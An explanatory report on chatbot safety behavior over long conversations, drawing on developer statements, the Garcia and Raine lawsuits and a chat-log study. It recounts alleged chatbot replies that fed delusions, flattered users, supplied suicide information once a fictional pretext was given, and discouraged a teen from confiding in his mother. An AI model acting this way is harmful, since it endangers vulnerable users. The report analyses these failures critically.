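# Decline of chatbot safety behavior over long conversations and months of use

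## What did developers admit about long conversations in 2025?

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse dangerous requests, direct people in crisis towards human help and avoid feeding delusions. In 2025, people publicly questioned whether this behavior lasts through a conversation of several hundred messages or months of daily use. Lawsuits and press reports described users who came to harm after very long exchanges, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in such exchanges.

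On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations than in "common, short exchanges." As messages accumulate, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT may correctly give a crisis line number when someone mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it may produce an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The acknowledgement was in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in emotional distress. The post appeared in the same week as a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide.

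The concession carries weight because OpenAI can see conversation logs and internal test results that outsiders cannot. It is also thin. OpenAI gave no failure rate for short conversations or for long ones, and no length at which the trouble starts, so "long" could mean 40 messages or 4,000. It offered no cause. Nor did it specify which of its models the statement covered, although it had made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT earlier that month. OpenAI did report that GPT-5 produced over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than the older GPT-4o, but it did not split that figure by length, and a reader cannot tell whether the improvement reached the long conversations. (OpenAI later put an updated GPT-5 at over 95% reliability in longer conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.)

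The same post described two other weaknesses that can appear in conversations of any length, so finding either one at message 300 does not show that length caused it. OpenAI's classifiers, which are separate models that label messages or replies as safe or unsafe, had sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less severe than it was. ChatGPT also might not recognize the danger when a user claims to be invincible after two nights without sleep, and could reinforce the idea by exploring it with apparent curiosity.

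OpenAI also said it was researching ways to ensure that a person who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens a new one still gets an appropriate response. This implies that in August 2025 the company could not count on that happening. Unlike degradation over a long exchange, this problem can arise in a short chat, because the model may lack the information it needs from the earlier one.

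### How a chatbot reads a long conversation

A language model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, stay the same throughout a conversation. The conversation changes only the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes a reply.

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. In the first turn, the model reads the operator's instructions and the user's message. In each later turn, it reads the instructions, the new message and all the earlier turns, unless the product has cut or summarized the oldest ones to save space. If the instructions are 2,000 words long and each turn is 300, the instructions make up nearly everything the model reads at the first turn and about 3% of it at turn 200.

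The same weights produce a worse reply when given a longer and different text, so OpenAI's statement that training "may degrade" cannot mean that something inside the model wears out. A new chat that carries nothing over from earlier ones should therefore restore the model's original behavior.

Over three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had found a mathematical formula on which the future of the world depended. Google's Gemini helped to break the belief. In a passage excerpted in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), the New York Times reporters Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman explained that Gemini received the whole fantastical scenario in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had received it piece by piece. That is plausible, but Gemini was also trained differently from ChatGPT, so we can't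 separate the effect of a fresh start from the effect of a different model in this case.

Several safeguards act on this process at different points. One is safety training, which changes the model's weights. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said it uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for appropriate answers. The company defines "appropriate" partly from people's feedback and partly from its own view of the character Claude should have. OpenAI similarly trains ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language.

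The system prompt contains the operator's instructions, which the model reads as part of its context. On Claude's apps, it opens every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, and the company revises it periodically. Because the prompt comes first, each new turn puts more text between the instructions and the message the model must answer.

Classifiers run separately from the model that writes the replies. OpenAI uses them to block replies that go against its safety training. Anthropic has one that scans active chats for signs of suicidal thinking and shows a banner with helplines, whatever the main model writes. In a product that blocks unsafe replies, one reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it. In its statement about long conversations, OpenAI discussed the model's training but did not say whether its classifiers also do worse as a chat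 grows.

Memory features carry information from earlier chats into new ones. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) described ChatGPT's ability to refer to previous conversations as an added difficulty for consistent safety behavior. If memory omits a disclosure of suicidal intent, the next chat begins without that warning, while if it retains a user's conviction that he has been chosen for a mission, the next chat may begin with the delusion already partly established. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026, Claude's memory excludes topics such as health or beliefs unless the user chooses to include them. That default should make a carried-over delusion less likely, but presumably a carried-over warning sign as well.

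### Three timescales

In public discussion, people often use "long conversation" for both a session of several hours and a year of daily use. The mechanics differ enough that it helps to distinguish three timescales.

Within one long chat, the model's weights normally stay fixed while the context grows. OpenAI's remark about degradation concerns this case. Across many chats, the context starts again each time, apart from whatever memory carries over, so a user may send thousands of messages without ever having a long conversation. Over months, the developer replaces the model and rewrites its instructions, so its behavior can change from one day to the next for reasons unrelated to what the user wrote.

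Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, a Spanish-language page of dated system prompts, has one version from 24 November 2025 and a reworded one from 18 January 2026. A prompt for a newer model, Opus 4.7, followed in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September. Someone who used the latest Claude model every day over those nine months would have talked to several models under several sets of instructions. Outsiders cannot fully work out which ones, because for current models Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt and uses others in some chats, including those with web search turned on.

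Updates can also improve safety behavior, as OpenAI reported for GPT-5. When a lawsuit describes harm that built up over half a year, all of these processes may have been at work at the same time, and the length of use alone does not show which one mattered.

### Decline and accumulation

A person who sends more messages gives the chatbot more chances to fail, even if it performs as well at the end of a conversation as at the beginning.

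Call the chance that a given reply is unsafe the per-reply failure rate, *p*. If *p* stays constant and the replies are independent of each other, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each reply independently has a 1% chance of a safety failure, the chance of at least one failure is 18% over 20 replies and 87% over 200, even though the chatbot's safety behavior hasn't declined. In this report, "decline" means that *p*, the chance of failure on each reply, rises as the conversation gets longer.

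OpenAI's example of a chatbot that gives the crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then breaks its rules many messages later, does not by itself show that the chatbot's training has weakened. A model with a constant failure rate of 1% per reply would often behave the same way. About 86% of its 200-reply conversations would start with a safe reply and contain an unsafe one later. In about half of the 200-reply conversations that contain a failure, the first one would come after the 56th reply. OpenAI's statement is an admission of decline because of its general claim about degrading training, and OpenAI published no data with which to check that claim.

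Counting the conversations that contain a failure is a poor way to detect decline. Suppose one model's rate of unsafe replies stays at 1%, while another's climbs evenly from 1% at the first reply to 5% at the 200th. An unsafe reply would appear in 87% of the first model's 200-reply conversations and more than 99% of the second's. That gap looks modest, even though the second model is failing five times as often by the end. Detecting the decline requires comparing the failure rate early in the conversation with the rate late in it.

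Real replies are not independent, which complicates the formula. An unsafe reply stays in the context, and the model reads it before writing the next one. Anthropic noted in its December post that a model reads earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, which makes a change of direction harder. Failures may therefore cluster. Suppose one conversation in ten has a 10% failure rate and the other nine have no failures. The average is still 1%, but only about 10% of 200-reply conversations would contain any unsafe replies, and those would contain around 20 each. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether everyone faces a small risk or a few people face a grave one.

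The failure rate can also rise because the user changes. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary messages and 5% of messages from someone in crisis. If a user starts with homework and falls into despair over three months, the failure rate in that user's log rises fiftyfold, even though the model still responds to each kind of message as it did on the first day. This isn't decline in the sense above, but the product still isn't safe.

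OpenAI later observed in *Our commitment to community safety* that a message can seem harmless alone and still form part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. A safeguard that checks messages one at a time will miss such a pattern however well it works, at turn 5 as much as at turn 500. OpenAI announced changes aimed at this problem in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

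These distinctions make no difference to the person who receives the unsafe reply, but they affect which remedy would work. Restarting a conversation could help if safety behavior declines as the conversation gets longer. It does little about the risk that accumulates over many messages if the user carries on in a new window. Only a lower failure rate or fewer messages would reduce that risk.

### Microsoft's turn limit of February 2023

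Microsoft acknowledged trouble with long chats before OpenAI did. In February 2023 it opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and within days users were publishing strange exchanges with it. According to GeekWire, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that his exchange had unsettled him so much that he could not sleep.

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the intended tone. The company suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. It added that the tone problem took a lot of prompting and that most people would not run into it.

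In a second post under the same heading, Microsoft confirmed that it was capping Bing chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a user's question and Bing's reply. *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (OnMSFT, 2023) dates the limit to 17 February. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic and clear the context "so the model won't get confused." Microsoft expected few complaints because most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. By the following week, it had raised the session limit to six turns and intended to raise it further.

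These Microsoft posts are in some ways more informative than the ones OpenAI published two and a half years later. Microsoft said problems appeared at about 15 questions, proposed causes, and limited conversations to a third of that length. However, the posts were about a search product's odd and sometimes hostile tone, not about people in crisis. The model was also far older than those of 2025, so the 15-question figure is weak evidence about later chatbots.

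The cap shows the difference between decline and accumulation. Clearing the context every five turns prevents a long history from building up, but the user still has 50 turns a day, spread over ten or more sessions. If the failure rate were a constant 1% per turn, the chance of at least one bad reply in a day of full use would be about 39%.

### What other developers said

Anthropic came closest to OpenAI's admission, though less visibly. Its system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, published in *System Prompts* in autumn 2025, contain the sentence "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." To counter this, Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the user's message, just before the model's reply.

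The sentence is about instructions, not safety training, but the two overlap. The same prompts include instructions to avoid reinforcing the beliefs of someone who shows signs of mania or psychosis, and to watch for a growing detachment from reality in conversations that began harmlessly. If the model follows its instructions less closely late in a conversation, it may follow these less closely too. "Forget" is imprecise, since the instructions normally remain in the text that the model reads. In January 2026 Anthropic reworded the passage for Opus 4.5 to say that the reminder "exists to help Claude remember its instructions." The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, in a later edition of Anthropic's *System Prompts*, keeps both the reminder and the softer wording.

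Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, told the New York Times in August 2025 that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognizing that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course. She said Anthropic was discouraging delusional spirals, in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs, by having Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern at grandiose ideas or shifts in mood.

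In December 2025, Anthropic reported results for single messages and for longer conversations, but these came from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure a decline. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of scenarios that ran over several turns. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%. In the longer scenarios, Anthropic also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so the model had more ways to fall short.

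Another test in the same post further weakens the case that scores fall steadily as conversations get longer. Anthropic took real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly and had newer models continue them from the middle, a method it calls prefilling. Anthropic considers this the harder test, yet Opus 4.5 scored 91% on it, above its 86% in the multi-turn scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 78% to 73%, and Opus 4.1 from 56% to 36%. Anthropic ran all of these evaluations without the system prompt, so they don't test whether Claude "forgets" its instructions.

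Character.AI, whose companion chatbots play friends, partners and fictional characters, took the most drastic action of any developer but admitted the least about its models. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then, according to Fortune (2025). In a statement carried by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company referred to questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly," which is a concern about the effects of long use on users rather than about failures in the chatbots' replies.

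No comparable admission from Google or Meta has come to light, though their 2025 statements have not been searched thoroughly enough to rule one out. When the New York Times asked about delusional conversations, a Google spokesman pointed to a corporate page warning that chatbots sometimes prioritize plausible-sounding text over accuracy, a problem that isn't specific to long conversations. During the same months, Meta was answering criticism about minors. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes new rules for teenagers' chatbot use, which followed a Reuters report on an internal document that deemed it acceptable for Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. That dispute concerned what Meta's written policy allowed in chats of any length.

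## What do the lawsuits say happened over weeks and months?

The fullest public accounts of harm after months of chatbot use come from lawsuits by two families whose sons died by suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III, who had started talking to companion chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI, at 14. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had used ChatGPT, a general assistant.

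Both accounts come from complaints, the documents plaintiffs file to start a lawsuit and state what they intend to prove. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to quote in them. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023 and died on 28 February 2024, ten and a half months later. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which decided whether the case could go ahead, summarizes his mother's account of those months. Sewell talked to many characters, including a teacher and a supposedly licensed therapist, but mostly to figures from *Game of Thrones*, above all Daenerys Targaryen.

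Garcia alleges that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. He later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. In November and December 2023 he had five sessions with a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know he used Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media. In an undated journal entry, Sewell wrote that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character and felt he had fallen in love with it.

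His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024, after he got into trouble at school. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to do so as soon as possible, and moments later he took his own life.

Neither Sewell nor the character mentioned death in those last messages. A classifier given only those messages would detect romantic role play. But Garcia says that in an earlier conversation the same character had asked Sewell whether he had a plan for suicide and had dismissed his reason for hesitating. Anyone who knew about that exchange would interpret the last messages very differently.

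Garcia's account contains little evidence that the chatbots' behavior got worse. She alleges that characters drew her son, Sewell, into romantic and sexual exchanges from the time he began using the app, and that the company built them to pass for real people. Sewell changed more clearly over the ten months, withdrawing from school and family and growing dependent on one character. If her account is right, the same affectionate replies became more dangerous because he had changed.

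It is also hard to put events in order, because several of the quoted exchanges are dated only "sometime prior to his death." Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and where a reply in Sewell's chats is labeled "edited," Garcia's lawyers could not tell what the original had been. They stated that the screenshots in the complaint were unedited unless they carried that label.

The defendants, who included Google and Character Technologies' two founders, asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 it let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling contains no finding about what happened to Sewell.

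Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output is speech, which its users have a First Amendment right to receive. The court agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The court wrote that the defendants had likened the characters to those in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. It also treated the app as a product, subject to product liability law, to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The only claim it dismissed on the merits was for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

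The court's examples of alleged design defects were the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. By Garcia's account, these defects were equally present in Sewell's first chat and his last. She could therefore make her case without claiming that safety behavior declines as conversations get longer, and the court did not need to consider whether it does. A family that does make that claim would have to persuade a court that the decline is a product defect and that they are not simply objecting to what the chatbot said.

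The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury will weigh Garcia's evidence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) gives more dates. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish, and in October he used it to learn California's driving rules. Late that fall he wrote that he felt lonely, bored and without happiness. According to the complaint, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings, but did not suggest a mental health professional. In December he wrote that, when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT told him that he was not alone and that many people with anxiety find solace in imagining an "escape hatch."

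The Raines say Adam first discussed suicide methods with ChatGPT in January 2025. By their account, he repeatedly asked about a method, received information, sometimes with crisis resources, and then asked for more. On 10 March he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It replied that he was describing suicidal ideation. When he told it more, it said that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to.

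By the family's account, Adam first attempted suicide around 22 March and harmed himself three more times by 4 April. ChatGPT's alleged replies in those two weeks varied widely, sometimes within a day. On 24 March it suggested clothes that would hide an injury. On 27 March it warned him that what he had done could kill him and suggested medical attention. A few hours later, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was wise "to avoid opening up to your mom about this kind of pain." On 4 April it gave him first-aid advice, then moved on to his depression when he played down the injuries.

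Two days later, the Raines say, ChatGPT discussed Adam's plan for his death as if it were a piece of writing and called it "darkly poetic." On his last night, 10–11 April, it allegedly helped him take alcohol from his parents without waking them and answered technical questions about his preparations, even after he had made clear what they were for.

On 21 March, Adam asked ChatGPT about a method, and it resisted and gave him crisis resources. When he answered that he was building a character, it gave him the information. OpenAI presents such pretexts as a deliberate way around its safeguards. The Raines reply that Adam learned this one from ChatGPT, which had offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. Whoever is right, ChatGPT gave way after one message, which suggests that a claim of fiction could get past the safeguard in a short conversation too. Adam's long history with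 ChatGPT may have made this easier, but the exchange alone does not show that.

Over these months, Adam's messages went from homework questions to statements that he would kill himself that night. According to the Raines, his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a peak above 650 messages a day. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT. These changes would produce more failures, and more serious ones, even if the model's behavior had stayed the same. To tell whether the model had also become less safe, someone would have to send it one of Adam's April messages with and without the history that preceded it.

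### Two explanations in one complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine explain ChatGPT's behavior in two ways. In most of the complaint, they argue that it worked as OpenAI intended. In the opening pages of their original *Complaint* (2025), they blamed a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner, constant availability and heightened sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement at the user's expense. In the amended version, they also blamed two changes to OpenAI's written rules for the model.

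OpenAI's early rules told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation." The new guidance, which TIME quoted too, also told the model not to encourage self-harm. The Raines allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards in an "intentional decision" to put engagement first.

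The dates fit this account less well than the lawyers suggest. The May 2024 rules were in force before Adam opened his first chat, so they cannot explain why replies would get worse while he was using the product. His parents say ChatGPT was already giving him information about methods in January 2025, before the February rules took effect. The Raines point out that his use rose sharply after the February change. The change may have contributed, but his crisis was deepening in the same weeks, and we cannot separate the two effects using one user's history.

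The Raines also argue that ChatGPT's safeguards broke down, and they quote OpenAI's August 2025 statement that safety training may degrade in long conversations. They cite two scores OpenAI published for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, which were 100% when testers sent a single prompt and 73.5% over several rounds of conversation. The scores came from different tests, so conversation length is only one possible reason for the gap.

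The two explanations compete because a model that follows permissive rules from the start has not declined. Lawyers can plead both as alternatives, and different replies may have had different causes. But the reply about an "escape hatch," which the family treats as the first serious failure, came when Adam first confided thoughts of suicide. That timing fits poor design better than a decline over time.

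OpenAI's statement was about a single conversation getting longer, and it's unclear how much of Adam's use took that form. His parents mention "thousands of chats" and more than 300 "chats" a day, by which they may mean individual messages. If he often started new conversations, some of the worst replies could have come near the beginning of one, with only ChatGPT's memory feature linking it to earlier ones.

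### What OpenAI's systems allegedly detected

OpenAI's moderation technology scores messages and uploaded images for self-harm and other dangerous content. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 and called the chatbot his "primary lifeline." The Raines say OpenAI still never stopped a conversation with him, although ChatGPT refused when he asked for a picture of a public figure.

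These numbers support the claim that OpenAI had warning signs, but they are weaker evidence that ChatGPT's replies got worse, because they count self-harm content and not unsafe answers. The Raines write that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold while Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his use also increased tenfold, and the share of messages with self-harm language hardly changed. This estimate is rough because the figures are vague, and the total of 377 implies that some weeks had well over 20 such messages. The counts also don't distinguish passing remarks from statements of intent.

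The Raines also report that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam, who mentioned it 213 times. They present this as a sign that the chatbot kept returning to the subject. But a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions probably include many of the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defense. Chatbots also tend to write longer messages than their users do, which can raise their count.

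Part of the alleged detection is hypothetical. The Raines write that OpenAI's technology could examine whole conversations for patterns such as growing isolation or farewells, and that applying it to Adam's chats "would have revealed textbook warning signs." This matters for negligence, since a company may be at fault for failing to use a tool it has, but it does not mean that OpenAI's systems raised a warning and someone ignored it.

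On the last night, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations. His parents say OpenAI's system gave it a self-harm score of 0%, which they contrast with the company's claim of up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting such content. If the system scored the picture without considering the rest of the conversation, it would presumably have given the same score in September, so the 0% would not be evidence of decline.

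### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and said his full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. In the answer, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said Adam told ChatGPT that he had shown several significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that in his last weeks he told it he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and they had ignored him. The company also pointed to other sources he consulted about suicide.

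The rest of the defense concerns ChatGPT's terms of use. Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, reported that OpenAI said he should not have used ChatGPT without parental consent or bypassed its protective measures. OpenAI's usage policies, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The company's lawyers also say that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

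The two sides largely agree that Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts, but they dispute what this means for the case. His parents quote him in their complaint telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The family has to establish causation to win, and if Adam was already at high risk, it is harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But an earlier illness does not make an unsafe reply safer, and Adam had told ChatGPT about his.

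According to reports, OpenAI's point about ignored cries for help is based on what Adam told ChatGPT. Those statements are evidence of how he saw his situation, but the Raines say the chatbot helped form that view. They quote a 24 March exchange in which he wrote that his mother had failed to notice an injury. ChatGPT replied that this felt like confirmation of his worst fears and that he was not invisible to it. A jury would have to consider whether such replies influenced his later statements about his family.

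The argument from the terms of use concerns legal responsibility, not how the model behaved. OpenAI blames the death partly on "unforeseeable use," which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it had written rules for conversations about suicide. Its claim that Adam disguised his intentions is stronger for messages in which he invoked fiction, as on 21 March, than for those in which, according to the complaint, he told ChatGPT outright that he was going to kill himself. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

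OpenAI also objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint included "selective portions" of the chats that need more context, and wrote that the company had given the transcripts to the court under seal. The objection is fair, but it also applies to OpenAI's own filing, because its count of more than 100 referrals is a selection from the log too.

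### Many referrals and a late failure

The figure of 100 referrals is compatible with the claim that ChatGPT failed Adam at the end. If each of the 377 flagged messages called for a careful answer, and ChatGPT had a 99% chance of giving one each time, it would be expected to fail about four times, and the chance of at least one failure would be 98%. At 95%, it would be expected to give about 358 careful answers and fail about 19 times, which is enough to account for the most disturbing exchanges in a complaint.

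A referral also does not make the rest of a reply safe. The Raines allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam information about suicide methods and crisis resources together. Such a reply would count among both OpenAI's 100 referrals and the family's examples of harm. The family also alleges that when Adam said he would kill himself that night, ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation.

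The total also can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT became less reliable, because it comes without dates. In a hypothetical case, Adam sends three messages a week that call for a referral in January and gets two referrals, then sends 20 a week in April and gets eight. The weekly number of referrals quadruples, but the share of messages that receive one falls from 67% to 40%. ChatGPT could have passed 100 referrals with either a falling rate like this or a steady one.

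OpenAI has the records needed to settle this. If it showed that ChatGPT referred Adam to help as often in April as in January, for similarly serious messages, that would be good evidence that referrals didn't decline. The family could also use the same log to argue that they did.

### Later suits and the California proceeding

By the time OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit, it faced seven more suits, filed in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter, negligence and breaches of product liability and consumer protection law, according to Sky News' *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* (2025). Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide, and the other three come from living users, including Allan Brooks, who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions or psychological crises.

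In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in Connecticut that August. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid belief that people around him, including his mother, were plotting against him. In a case like this, a safeguard would also need to protect the people the user has come to fear. A helpline number does little for them because it is meant for users who may hurt themselves.

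A complaint filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026 also concerns delusion. The woman who filed it alleges that GPT-4o encouraged a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea, and told him that his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry. Her lawyers argue that OpenAI designed the model "to never say no." As in most of the Raine complaint, the alleged fault was present from the first message.

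Kentucky has also sued Character.AI over the risks its chatbots pose to children. A state that sues over a company's business practices usually has less need than a bereaved family to prove that a particular conversation caused a death. Such cases may therefore depend more on what a company knew and told the public than on the order of events in one user's chats.

A California court has brought several of the ChatGPT cases together in one proceeding so that a single judge can manage their shared questions. OpenAI announced this on 27 February in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and said the court would soon assign the judge. Plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that they planned to file more cases, which OpenAI expected to join the same proceeding. The company gave no trial date. The Raines have asked for a jury, but no verdict is known in any of these cases.

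### What complaints can establish about timing

A complaint that quotes dated messages can establish the order of events, whether or not readers accept its theory of the case. In the Raines' complaint, the alleged reply about Adam confiding in his mother came hours after ChatGPT had urged him to get medical attention. OpenAI has objected more to missing context than to the wording of the quotations. If the quotations are accurate, safe and unsafe replies alternated late in Adam's use, and ChatGPT could fail even after months in which it had often pointed him to help.

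The Raines' amended complaint gives two dates for the offer to help with a suicide note. The opening pages place it five days before Adam's death, but the detailed account places it in the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. The difference matters when judging whether replies got worse in the final week.

A larger problem is that lawyers quote the worst replies they can find, and a distressed user gives a chatbot more occasions for bad replies near the end. A complaint would therefore tend to show a worsening pattern even if the chatbot had failed at the same rate throughout. Complaints mostly leave out ordinary replies, which rarely help a plaintiff but are needed to tell whether the rate changed.

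Selection also affects which users become plaintiffs. Heavy users give a chatbot more chances to fail, so many plaintiffs would be heavy users even if a long history had no effect on the model. People who used a chatbot for months without harm do not sue, and OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users. A handful of lawsuits cannot establish the rate of harm for either long or short use.

In their complaints, the families argue that the chatbots caused harm, and they point to the order of events. Sewell's mood darkened after he began using Character.AI, and Adam's darkened after he began confiding in ChatGPT. But a person in growing distress may also turn to a chatbot more, which would produce the same sequence. In both cases, distress and chatbot use may well have increased each other. Garcia settled, so no trial will test her account, and the Raines' case has not yet gone to trial.

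More of Adam's log may become public before then. In a 17 December 2025 update to its November post, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts under seal and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest. With the complete log, outsiders could compare how ChatGPT answered similar messages in January and April.

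## What do the chat logs of harmed users show?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations shared by 19 people who say chatbots harmed them. The logs include ordinary replies that a plaintiff's lawyer would leave out. Many of the 19 came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, and some had already appeared in news stories. One of the 19 died by suicide.

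The researchers counted individual messages, two of which make one turn. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the longest had 5,067 messages. The shorter half of the conversations can contain at most 9% of all messages, so most messages were in the longer ones. Eleven of the logs are dated, and each spans between 11 months and almost three years.

Two users account for nearly half of all the messages in the logs, while five users supplied only one conversation each. Any figure for the whole collection therefore mostly describes a few people.

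### Labeling the messages

The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A language model then assigned codes to each message, using the three preceding messages as context. To check the model's labels, the researchers had three people independently rate each of 560 messages, 20 per code. The model matched the majority rating 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was .566. The kappa among the human raters was only slightly higher, at .613.

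Among 280 messages drawn at random, the model applied the code under review 49 times, while the human majority applied it 25 times, so shares based on the model's labels are probably too high. The model was good at spotting a chatbot's romantic interest (kappa .898) but poor at spotting replies that gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance (.237).

According to the later summary by Moore and colleagues, more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gave conflicting figures for sycophancy, so the later figure is safer to use. "Sycophancy" is a broad category here that includes both claims that a user's idea will change the world and replies that merely restate what the user said. Those restatements made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages.

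The first version also gave conflicting figures for romantic interest, with 19 of 19 users in one place and 15 of 19 in another. The later summary says 15 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. That matches the number who did so in at least five messages, so the two figures may reflect different cutoffs.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read all 81 messages that the model had labeled as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them. After those 69 messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of cases. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

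Both percentages cover the next three messages, which normally include two chatbot replies. A chatbot that ignored the disclosure in its first reply but offered a helpline in its second would count toward the 56.4%. The 9.9% is less certain than it looks, because the researchers hand-checked the users' messages but not every reply. When people reviewed ten replies that the model had labeled as facilitating self-harm, they agreed with the label on only three. Those ten came from the whole collection, and the label may be more accurate for replies to someone who has just mentioned suicide, but the true number could well be below seven.

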